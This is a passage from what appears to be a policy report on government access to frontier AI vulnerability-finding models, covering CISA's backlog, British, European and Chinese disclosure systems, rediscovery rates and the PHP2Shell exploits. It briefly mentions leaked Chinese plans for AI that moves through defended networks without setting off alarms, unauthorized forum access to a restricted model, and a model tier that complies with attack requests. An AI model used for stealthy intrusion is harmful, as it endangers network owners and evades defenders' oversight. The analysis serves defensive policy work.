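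In June Mullin had told the same committee that CISA needed 2,800 people, and he promised to refill about 600 jobs. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that by 9 September the agency had hired about 250 people who were still waiting for security clearances. If all 250 joined the 2,200 and nobody else left, CISA would still be 350 short of Mullin's figure. But the president's 2027 budget proposed cuts of up to 766 posts and $707 million, Axios reported. The administration was moving $800 million to buy chips for the spy agencies, which is more than the entire proposed cut to CISA's budget.

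Mullin insisted that CISA had "not missed a mission". Walkinshaw reasonably asked why it then needed hundreds more people. But total headcount is a crude measure of whether CISA can use Mythos, because many of its employees work on physical security or emergency communications, and a small team can scan a lot of code. The shortage probably matters more after the scanning, when somebody has to confirm the results, persuade a department to act, or help a water company that has no security staff.

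CISA seems to be hiring with this in mind. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, is putting operational teams and regional staff first, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (2026). The agency has also adopted what PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) calls "ruthless" prioritisation, a sensible response to taking on new AI duties with too few people.

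Cyber Command's budget request for a project on AI in cyber operations rose from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*. But its pilot projects are scattered across the organisation, and one official complained that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing". Several people told Matishak that the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, should bring the projects together. The Pentagon is also still training the people who would use such tools, and made AI a "fundamental requirement" in cybersecurity training only in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

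### A thousand suspected flaws

When a model reports a flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, work out whether an attacker could reach it and, if it is real, repair it. The number of flaws shrinks quickly at each step. Anthropic said Mythos had detected 23,000 potential flaws in about 1,000 open-source projects, according to a headline in SecurityWeek. That total includes minor bugs and false alarms, but even among the serious flaws Anthropic had formally reported by late May, only one in seven had a fix.

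A made-up example shows what this could mean for a department. Suppose Veterans Affairs runs a strong model over its own code, with these results:

- The first scan reports 1,000 suspected flaws (assumed).
- 60% of the suspected flaws are real (assumed).
- The department's team can check 50 reports a week (assumed).
- The team can fix 20 confirmed flaws a week (assumed).

If the department never scanned again, the team would finish checking after 20 weeks and fix the last of the 600 real flaws after 30. But programmers keep changing the code, and each new model finds flaws the last one missed. So suppose further scans add 100 suspected flaws a week, of which 60% are again real. Every figure in the table follows from these assumptions.

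| Weeks after the first scan | Reports nobody has checked | Confirmed flaws waiting for a fix | Flaws fixed so far | All real flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 2,300 | 260 | 520 | 1,640 |
| 52 | 3,600 | 520 | 1,040 | 2,680 |

After a year the team has fixed 1,040 flaws, and the number of known or suspected real flaws still open is more than four times what it was at the start. (The model didn't create these flaws. The department is safer than if it had never scanned, as long as nobody steals the list.)

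Hiring more people to check reports would not help by itself. If the team could check 100 reports a week, the pile of unchecked reports would stop growing, but with 20 fixes a week the number of open flaws would rise as fast as before, though more of them would be confirmed. Doubling the fixes alone would help only a little, because the team confirms just 30 flaws a week and can't fix flaws it hasn't confirmed. To keep the number of open flaws steady, the team would have to check twice as many reports and fix three times as many flaws.

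Sorting the flaws by danger takes far fewer resources. Assume that one real flaw in ten is dangerous and that the model can reliably pick these out for the team to fix first. The first scan would find 60 dangerous flaws, and each week would bring six more. At 20 fixes a week, the team would clear the dangerous ones in about five weeks and then keep up. This is the best argument for CISA's new approach and for its June directive, which lets departments put off minor repairs. But it depends heavily on accurate sorting, and two flaws that look minor can be dangerous together.

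The assumed work rates may also be too low. Models can reproduce flaws and draft repairs as well as find them, and a team that trusts them with this could work much faster. But the team would still need to test each repair on the systems that depend on it.

The team would have other repairs to do. Microsoft's September batch of fixes alone covered nearly 1,000 bugs, according to The Record. On Tuesday 27 October, CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Attackers were already using the flaws, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026). A team that spends two days on such an order has to put off the repairs on its own list.

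Rushing to patch software can also disrupt services. In mid-November, a week of outages grounded flights across the United States and disrupted banking and email. Walkinshaw said that federal officials had shared no evidence of a cyberattack. Transportation officials linked the halt in flights to work on replacing old equipment. Many of the other failures appeared to come from companies and agencies hurrying to patch weaknesses that AI tools had found.

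That same week, the NSA's classified communications network, NSANet, went down. A series of software upgrades may have caused the failure, and there were no immediate signs of an attack, according to *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the upgrades were meant to fix flaws that an AI model had found.

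## How do other governments divide access?

Other governments must also decide which agencies get access, but the strongest models belong to American companies. A British or German agency therefore needs the developer's agreement and, since June, at least the tolerance of the US government.

To compare the systems, it helps to know which body receives a model first, who passes it on to the rest of the government, and whether the people who defend public networks work inside an intelligence service.

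| | First to receive a restricted American model | Who passes it on | Are the defenders inside an intelligence service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI, for testing | White House offices, for civilian agencies | The NSA's are, CISA's are not |
| Britain | AISI, for testing | A cyber coordination centre, with AISI's help | Yes |
| Germany | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| France | Unclear | Unclear | No |
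| EU institutions | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The European Commission helped to arrange ENISA's access | No |
| China | None known | Nobody needs to, for models that anyone can download | Some are |

### Britain's testers

AISI is part of the civilian science ministry. Rishi Sunak created it as prime minister because, he said, companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

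AISI depends on the companies' consent to test their models before release. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of such tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites a Financial Times report. Anthropic gave no reason. Comparable American organisations did get the model, and British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

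Other events that autumn make protectionism a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that it had also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In between, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The mention of the US Government suggests that Washington had some say in what a British tester could examine, but it doesn't show how much.

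### From the testers to the departments

British banks expected to get Mythos soon after AISI did. On 16 April an Anthropic executive promised it to them within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026), a weaker source, described talks about giving British companies supervised access through AISI.

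About six weeks after the launch, UK banks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share it but that access had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). His account is consistent with the White House's objection in late April to expanding Project Glasswing.

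Government departments fared better, though perhaps with other models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC and the science ministry run together, held weekly hackathons for a month. Teams from nine government organisations got access to frontier models, and specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped them search code the government had already published. In June, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that the teams had made 407 findings, some critical. They spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 a finding.

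The most alarming flaw was in code that supports an important digital service. When an outsider posted a comment on a proposed change to the code, an automated job copied the comment into a command and ran it. An outsider could therefore have run any program on the machine doing the job, stolen the passwords it used, and perhaps altered the service's code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

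The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how differently the teams worked. One team ran six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous one's work, and then had a person check every line. Another ran ordinary scanning programs first, then asked the models to combine the results into possible attack routes. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Claude.

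So at least one team probably used an Anthropic model, but it may have been an ordinary version of Claude. The centre names Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress but doesn't say which models the teams had. The pilot is good evidence that AISI and the NCSC helped departments use frontier models, but not that they gave anyone access to Mythos. Access to Mythos may not have mattered much, because the centre concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well, as long as people organised the work properly.

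Published code was also easy to start with because the departments had already checked that it was safe to release, so sending it to a model company's servers revealed little. In the next phase, the centre planned to add unpublished government code, which includes the old payroll systems. By October, two pilots had found and dealt with more than 1,000 potential flaws, and the government was extending the programme.

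In early June, American technology chiefs were complaining that nobody had told them whether or how they could scan their own networks with Mythos. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* that on 2 June, by contrast, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a London conference that frontier models were "democratizing pentesting and red teaming" in the British government and finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. Britain seems to have gained time by starting with public code and whatever models it could get, while the American departments waited for Mythos.

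### Why the NCSC belongs to GCHQ

The NCSC opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ. George Osborne, the chancellor who had announced it the year before, argued that GCHQ had expertise the government could not duplicate elsewhere. GCHQ's staff study how foreign hackers work, and much of what they learn is secret.

In 2018 Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that if the NCSC were separate from GCHQ, the spies would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be "much less likely to see those vulnerabilities and have a voice" in what happened to them (Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). His argument has some support from the United States, where secrecy kept the NSA's attack signatures from many civilian defenders.

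The arrangement has drawbacks for companies. A company that reports a flaw to the NCSC is reporting it to part of GCHQ, a spy agency. If a developer gives the NCSC a model for defence only, GCHQ could also use it to break into a foreign ministry's systems. A contract could limit the model to NCSC staff, but the developer would have to trust GCHQ to enforce the limit. It is unclear whether GCHQ's intelligence staff have used Mythos.

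AISI partly avoids this problem because it is outside GCHQ. A company can lend AISI a model for testing without giving it to people whose job is hacking, although AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

### How GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw

Britain has its own equities process, which GCHQ (2018) published in November 2018.

Suppose a GCHQ analyst finds the missing check in Ferry. The case goes to a technical panel of experts from across the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC. The Equity Board sits above the panel and brings in other departments "as required". Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC. The board can pass a difficult case up to an oversight committee, which the NCSC's chief executive chairs. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes these bodies. It comes from IPCO, the office that inspects how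 British agencies use their surveillance powers.

By default, GCHQ tells Ferry's maker about the flaw. It can keep the flaw secret only if it finds "a clear and overriding national security benefit" in doing so. Its published criteria, which Tech Monitor reproduced, cover three matters.

- **Repair:** whether there is a workable way to get a fix to users, and whether disclosure would itself harm national security.
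- **Intelligence value:** what GCHQ could learn through the flaw, how far it relies on the flaw, and whether disclosure would damage other operations or partners.
- **Risk to the public:** how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, what damage that could do, and whether users could protect themselves without a fix, for example by changing a setting.

GCHQ may also stay silent about a flaw if disclosing it would make users less safe. For example, if Ferry's maker had gone out of business, attackers would learn from an announcement about a flaw that nobody was going to fix. If GCHQ keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

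Defenders have a stronger formal position in Britain than in the United States. The NCSC has the key role in the British process, as SecurityWeek pointed out, while the NSA runs the American secretariat. But the British process runs inside GCHQ, whereas the American board has ten permanent members from across the government. Robert Hannigan, a former GCHQ director, told The Cipher Brief that the British process did not involve other parts of government in the same way, and called this a feature of the British system.

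The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the UK's decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence community. The complaint is fair, because the health department has a say only if somebody decides that the case requires it, even though WannaCry showed how badly an unpatched flaw can hurt English hospitals.

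Another gap resembles the American exemption for partner agreements. SecurityWeek reported that each country's process excludes flaws the other has shared. If the NSA found the hole in Ferry and told GCHQ, the British board would not consider disclosing it, no matter how many British offices ran the program.

Unlike the American process, Britain's has an outside inspector, IPCO. It began visiting GCHQ in 2019, at first by invitation, and IPCO's *The Equities Process* says this oversight became a legal duty in December 2022. After its first two visits, IPCO reported that GCHQ made careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws. But it questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the cumulative risk of those decisions, and wanted the foreign secretary, who oversees GCHQ, to be better informed.

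The inspectors' question about total risk matters more now that models find flaws in bulk. A board could have a good reason to keep each of 200 flaws secret, yet together those flaws could leave the country much more exposed than any one of them would.

### Germany and France

Germany keeps its civilian cyber defenders separate from the people who build hacking tools. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) protects the federal government's networks and advises companies and the public. Since 2017, another office, ZITiS, has developed technology that the police and the domestic intelligence service use to get into suspects' phones and read encrypted messages. The separation is limited because both offices answer to the interior minister.

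A German company that tells the BSI about a flaw is therefore not telling a hacking agency, and a developer that gives the BSI a model for defence has less reason to worry that it will be used for hacking. By Levy's reasoning, however, this separation also makes the BSI less likely to hear about flaws that ZITiS or the foreign intelligence service would like to keep secret.

This separation did not get the BSI a model any sooner. In April its president, Claudia Plattner, said the agency was in contact with Anthropic and had learned something about how Mythos works from talking to the developers, but had not been able to test it (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*). Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*.

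France also separates cyber defence from spying. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, belongs to the prime minister's services, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the defence ministry. If ANSSI was among the eight agencies in Politico's report, it had heard nothing from Anthropic in April. It is unclear whether or when ANSSI received Mythos or one of OpenAI's cyber models.

Britain most likely leads because it already had a testing institute, AISI, that American developers knew and used. Where a government places its cyber defenders explains less, since AISI and Germany's BSI are both civilian bodies.

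### ENISA's five months

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the member states and employs no spies. It was still waiting for Mythos on 29 April, when Michael Theurer, the chief banking supervisor at Germany's central bank, urged the EU authorities to seek access for European banks, because only some American banks had the model (Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)).

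IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Its lead negotiator was George Osborne, the former chancellor who had put Britain's cyber defenders inside GCHQ.

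Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing that weekend. ENISA would be the first EU body to get Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have access (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*).

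In public, the Commission and ENISA said little more than that the meetings had been productive. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority was to agree on terms for "secure access". heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays a Financial Times report that one of the terms was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. It is sensible to settle this in advance because the company could learn where an agency's weaknesses are.

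In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it alongside GPT-6 Astra (TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). This was five months after the launch of Mythos Preview and three months after Anthropic's offer of access. ENISA did not get version 5.1, which was already out (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

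Anthropic and the White House, which had objected to a bigger programme, were responsible for most of the first two months of the wait. Responsibility for the next three months is harder to assign. The American export controls lasted less than three weeks, so negotiations over terms probably took up most of those three months. CISA, which didn't have to worry about a foreign company's reach, waited nine weeks in all.

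### The export ban and the Five Eyes warning

The US export order of 12 June cut off Mythos 5 but did little direct harm to allied agencies. Those with Mythos Preview could keep it, and ENISA did not yet have access. LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, a weak source, reports that ENISA and Anthropic met on 18 June, while the controls were in force.

The political effect was larger, because the order had shown that Washington could take a model away from every ally overnight. Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister responsible for both the BSI and ZITiS, warned that Germany had to get serious about AI or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims" (Newswav's *Minister*).

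Ten days after the order, the cyber defence chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and said "the timeline is not years, it is months". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) acknowledges that its advice is not new. It tells organisations to take systems off the internet where possible, install fixes faster, replace old equipment, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in.

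The chiefs also wrote that attackers already use AI and that "defenders must do the same". The timing was awkward, because the US government was then barring the defenders of four of the five countries from Mythos 5. The chiefs praised how the allies share threat information but did not promise to share models. OpenAI had gone further in April by briefing the Five Eyes on its cyber model, Axios reported.

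CISA is unusual among the Five Eyes cyber security agencies because it is not part of a signals intelligence agency. Of the six officials who signed the agencies' call to action, only CISA's Nick Andersen works outside one. Canada's Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, and Australia's is part of the Australian Signals Directorate. New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) describes the centre as part of that country's signals agency. In these three countries and Britain, a model given to the national cyber defence centre has therefore also reached the signals intelligence agency.

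### China's 48-hour rule

Western spies have to find or buy software flaws, but a 2021 regulation in China requires software makers to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* says the rule applies to organisations that do business in China, while the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says it applies to Chinese makers of network products.

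If Ferry's maker is covered and learns of the missing check on a Monday, it must tell the ministry by Wednesday. The maker probably won't have a tested fix by then, so the ministry will know about the flaw long before most customers have fixed it.

China's foreign ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks. It told Insurance Journal (2025) that they explicitly support giving the details to the makers of the affected products, including foreign makers. Even if that is true, the spies could also see the reports.

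The Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, carries out most of the country's cyber espionage abroad, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. The ministry appears to receive the flaws, which Lawfare reported pass through official agencies with links to state security. The Atlantic Council went further and concluded that the information reaches state-sponsored hackers who exploit it, according to The Record's interview with Dakota Cary, one of the researchers.

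China's Ministry of State Security also has a history of examining software flaws before they are made public. It is behind one of the country's national databases of flaws, and the security company Recorded Future found that the database was slow to publish some of them. When Recorded Future checked again later, someone had changed most of the dates, which hid the delay. Recorded Future thought the ministry wanted time to judge whether a flaw was useful for spying, according to Access Now, a digital rights group.

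Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, suggest the same thing. Its employees believed that exploits from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest, went through provincial security offices to contractors. One researcher who studied the files called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The files are evidence about contests, though, not the 48-hour rule. The sources establish fairly well where reported flaws go, but less well whether they are used for hacking, because none traces a particular flaw from a maker's report to a break-in.

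China has no separation like Germany's and no publicly known equivalent of the British or American equities process, which favours disclosure by default. The industry ministry is a civilian body, but defenders' reports appear to reach the spies routinely.

Much less is known about which Chinese agencies use which models. The developers of some of the best ones publish the weights, so any ministry can download them without being granted access. AISI tested two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds for the strongest models, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026.

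Chinese hackers may also be getting AI systems built for hacking. The Record reported that leaked technical documents outline efforts to build AI that can move through a defended network without setting off alarms. That is harder than AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which used a network that nobody was monitoring. But the documents only describe plans and don't show that such a system works.

The 48-hour rule could also give the Chinese state some of the benefit of models it doesn't have. If Duo's broader description is right, an American company that sells in China and uses Mythos to search its own products for flaws would have to report each one it found to the industry ministry within two days. This kind of defensive use is the purpose of Project Glasswing, and a better model would find more flaws to report.

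## Should intelligence agencies or civilian defenders come first?

The NSA had Mythos Preview by 19 April 2026, and CISA got it around 10 June. That gap of more than seven weeks probably had more to do with the White House's control over civilian agencies than with a decision to put intelligence agencies first. There are four main views on who should go first, though few people hold any of them in pure form.

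### Four possible orders

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports giving intelligence agencies early access. In May he said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. The NSA already employs people who can turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit, so it can use a strong model immediately. Some of what it learns also protects the public, because when it reads a foreign hacking unit's files, it can warn the unit's targets.

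Himes wanted the NSA to have early access, but he didn't say that CISA should wait. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department and thought people "across the government" should be looking at these models. Giving intelligence agencies exclusive early access goes further than he did, and it favours the agencies with the most reason to keep their findings secret. The NSA, for example, kept the flaw behind EternalBlue from Microsoft for more than five years.

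The opposite order would give CISA, the civilian departments and the makers of widely used software the models first. Anthropic comes closest to this view. It set up Project Glasswing for defence and gave many of the first places to companies whose software others depend on, although the NSA got the model too. Jason Healey and Michael Daniel lean the same way, arguing that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use. If a defender finds the flaw in Ferry and the maker fixes it, every office that installs the fix is safer, while a spy who uses the same flaw gets one ministry's files.

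However, CISA would still have to wait for Ferry's maker, and a head start does little for an agency that already has more findings than it can follow up. Delaying the NSA's access also wouldn't slow foreign hackers, who have their own models.

Two agencies can use the same model at once, so they may not need to take turns. OpenAI's September offer comes close to serving everyone together, because any federal, state, local or tribal body that can verify its identity may buy the Blue tier. No official has to rank the agencies, and no agency gets a period when it alone can search for flaws. But every new agency brings its own staff and contractors, which adds risk. A contractor's employee was among the forum users who got into Mythos Preview, and a launch across the whole government would add far more people in that position. OpenAI can offer Blue widely because Blue refuses nearly all requests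 for advanced attack techniques. The company is more careful with Red, which complies with them.

The last option is to have a testing body that neither spies nor defends a network decide the order in which agencies get models. Representative Lori Trahan and the Federation of American Scientists both want more independent judgement of models, though their proposals are about how dangerous a model is, not which agency should get it next. The United States used to be closer to this option. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the Biden administration routed the testing of frontier models through NIST, a civilian standards body, while the Trump administration has moved testing into the national security agencies.

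A tester has no operation to protect and no backlog to hide, so others can more easily trust its decisions. But it may know very little about which foreign networks are urgent targets or which departments could handle a thousand suspected flaws. It also has interests of its own. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, and both CAISI and Britain's AISI rely on developers to give them models before release.

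### The NSA as judge and user

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models need special handling, and that decision can affect which models the NSA gets to use early. The director may also have to judge products from companies the NSA wants as suppliers. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone acts in good faith, because an agency that wants access to every model will easily believe that every model is dangerous enough to need examining.

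The usual reply is that the NSA has skills and secure systems that other agencies lack. Someone has to judge whether a model's exploit is a serious threat or only a clever trick, and the NSA's exploit writers have done this for years. They also know attack methods too secret to show most Commerce staff, and can test a model against those methods on classified computers.

This is a good reason for the NSA to help design and run the test, but a weaker reason for its director to have the final say. The NCSC helped AISI with Zero Energy, and the United States could similarly let the NSA write the secret parts of a test and CAISI decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. CAISI would need more cleared staff, and the decision might take longer, but the NSA could not widen its own access without a second agency's agreement.

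### How often do two people find the same flaw?

How much the order matters depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find a flaw that an agency is keeping secret. Researchers call a second, independent find a rediscovery or a collision. If rediscovery almost never happens, the NSA can keep the hole in Ferry secret for a year with little added risk to Veterans Affairs. But if others find the hole within weeks, the NSA is protecting its own access while leaving everyone who runs Ferry open to attack.

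Two teams published estimates in 2017 of how often others find the flaws in a stockpile. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presented research from RAND, a think tank with historic ties to the US military. Ablon and Andy Bogart had obtained a private collection of zero-day exploits that a group they called BUSBY gathered between 2002 and 2016. They checked which of the flaws had since become public. Others had found about 5.7% of a given stockpile after a year and 40% after 14 years, CyberScoop reported. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk of discovery in the first 90 days was below 1%, and the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years.

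In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used bug reports instead. They collected more than 2,600 records of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed. They counted the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported before the details became public.

The first version of the study, in July, put the rate at which flaws are rediscovered at 15% to 20% a year, according to Schneier in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. This was too high because Chrome's database had labelled some reports as duplicates when Google's automatic testing system had produced both, or when one person had sent the same report twice. The team checked the records by hand and in October published a corrected overall rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox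 and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). For OpenSSL, it was only two of 57 flaws.

The July version also suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret. The team removed its thought experiment about intelligence agencies in October, and the revised abstract omits this estimate, so the estimate is best ignored.

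RAND's rate and the Harvard team's differ partly because they measure different things. RAND counted only flaws that became public, so it would have missed a Russian spy who found the same flaw and kept it secret. The Harvard team counted people who report bugs for money or credit, in software that many others are searching. A flaw that two such people report within a few weeks is probably easier to find than the ones an intelligence agency values most. The team also stopped counting once a flaw became public, which leaves out anyone who would have found it later.

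The Shadow Brokers leak of NSA tools provides a very small check. Somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in the tools (20%), though Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into this. RAND's collection resembles an intelligence agency's stockpile more than a browser's bug list does, so 5.7% is probably the better minimum estimate for the years before AI.

### One hundred flaws

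Suppose the NSA keeps 100 flaws secret for 90 days. If others find 5.7% of such flaws in a year, 94.3% remain undiscovered. Over 90 days, that share is 0.943 to the power of 90/365, or about 98.6%, so others would find about 1.4 of the 100.

The table shows the same calculation for other rates and periods. The 52-day column covers the time from the first report that the NSA had Mythos to when CISA got access to it.

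| Share found by others in a year | Where the rate comes from | Found in 52 days | Found in 90 days | Found in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, corrected | 1.9 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| 20% | Top of their original range | 3.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 60% | Assumed, for a world with strong AI models | 12 | 20 | 60 |

The calculation assumes that discoveries are spread evenly over time, but they bunch together. In their joint presentation *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) warned that the choice of period can change the rate significantly. RAND's own figure for 90 days is below 1%, so the 1.4 in the table is a little high. By contrast, Herr and colleagues noted that more than 60% of rediscoveries for Android and Chrome came within a month of the first report.

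For Android, the original version gave a 90-day rediscovery rate of 20%, and the team found no errors in the Android data when it corrected the rest. That means about 20 flaws in 100, not 5.4. The last row of the table has the same 90-day result, so it is less extreme than it may look. The Android data is from 2015 and 2016, long before models could do this work.

### Would a second model find it?

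No study like these two seems to exist for AI models, so the 60% is an assumption. The nearest evidence comes from tests of Mythos 5.2, which rediscovered about nine in ten of the published flaws that Anthropic tried it on. In the security firm's comparison, rival models found about five in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

These figures describe what happens when someone searches the same code with a second model. The yearly rate is that figure multiplied by the chance that someone does so within the year. If a second model finds five in six of the flaws, a 60% yearly rate requires about a 72% chance that someone else searches the program with a comparable model. That is easy to believe for Windows or Firefox. It is much less likely for a payroll system that only one department runs, so no single rate will suit every flaw.

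Five in six may also be too high. The firm presumably ran all the models similarly, while someone else might ask different questions or search a different part of the program. Even the same model can get different results each time. For example, Mythos Preview completed AISI's first simulated network in only three of ten attempts. People had already found the flaws in Anthropic's test, so these may be easier to find than flaws that are still hidden.

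Even so, the rediscovery rate for popular software has very likely risen since 2017, because far more people can now search it thoroughly. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that year that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or subject them to "more aggressive scrutiny". His team's rate turned out to be lower than he thought, but models may since have raised it.

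### What the sum omits

The sum leaves out the value of the intelligence. One of the 100 flaws might let the NSA read the plans for an attack on the power grid, and there is no common unit for comparing that with the risk to a hospital. The sum also counts all flaws equally, although a single flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can do more damage than the other 99 together.

Someone else who finds the same flaw may also be friendly. Everyone in the Harvard team's data reported the flaw, which led to a repair. When that happens, the public benefits even though the NSA loses its secret.

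A fix protects only the users who install it. Suppose that half the people who find a flaw second are hostile. Suppose also that if the NSA had disclosed all 100 flaws at once, half the users would have installed the fixes before any attack. Disclosure would then protect those users from ten flaws over the 90 days at the 60% rate, or from 0.7 flaws at RAND's rate. With slower patching, it would protect fewer users.

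At RAND's rate, even a modest intelligence gain could justify keeping most of the flaws for 90 days, but at 60% the NSA would need a very good reason to keep each one. This argument is more about what happens to the flaws than about who gets the model. The public would be better off if the NSA got a model first and reported most of the flaws it found within a week than if CISA got it first and had nobody free to check the results.

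### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, showed how little time defenders have once a flaw becomes known. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flaws were in PHP itself rather than in programs written with it, so almost any site that used PHP was at risk. An attacker could take over a server without a password.

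Researchers at two security firms, Wiz and Calif, had found the flaws in August while working with an OpenAI project. It is unclear whether the firms found them independently, which would be a case of rediscovery. Although the researchers wanted the flaws repaired, they had to keep them secret for about two months while PHP's maintainers prepared a fix for 21 October. Anyone else could have found the flaws in that time.

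*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reported that on 17 October an attacker tried to use the PHP2Shell flaws on a decoy server that Amazon runs to study hackers. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Someone involved in the repair may have leaked them, or someone else may have found them independently.

Three days later a user of the forum Hacker News leaked some of the details. By about 2 a.m. GMT on 21 October, exploits were reaching Amazon's decoys, 12 hours before the fix was due. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. French public bodies and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre took websites offline until they could install the fix. Many servers run outdated versions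 of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and the maintainers released no fix for versions older than 8.2.

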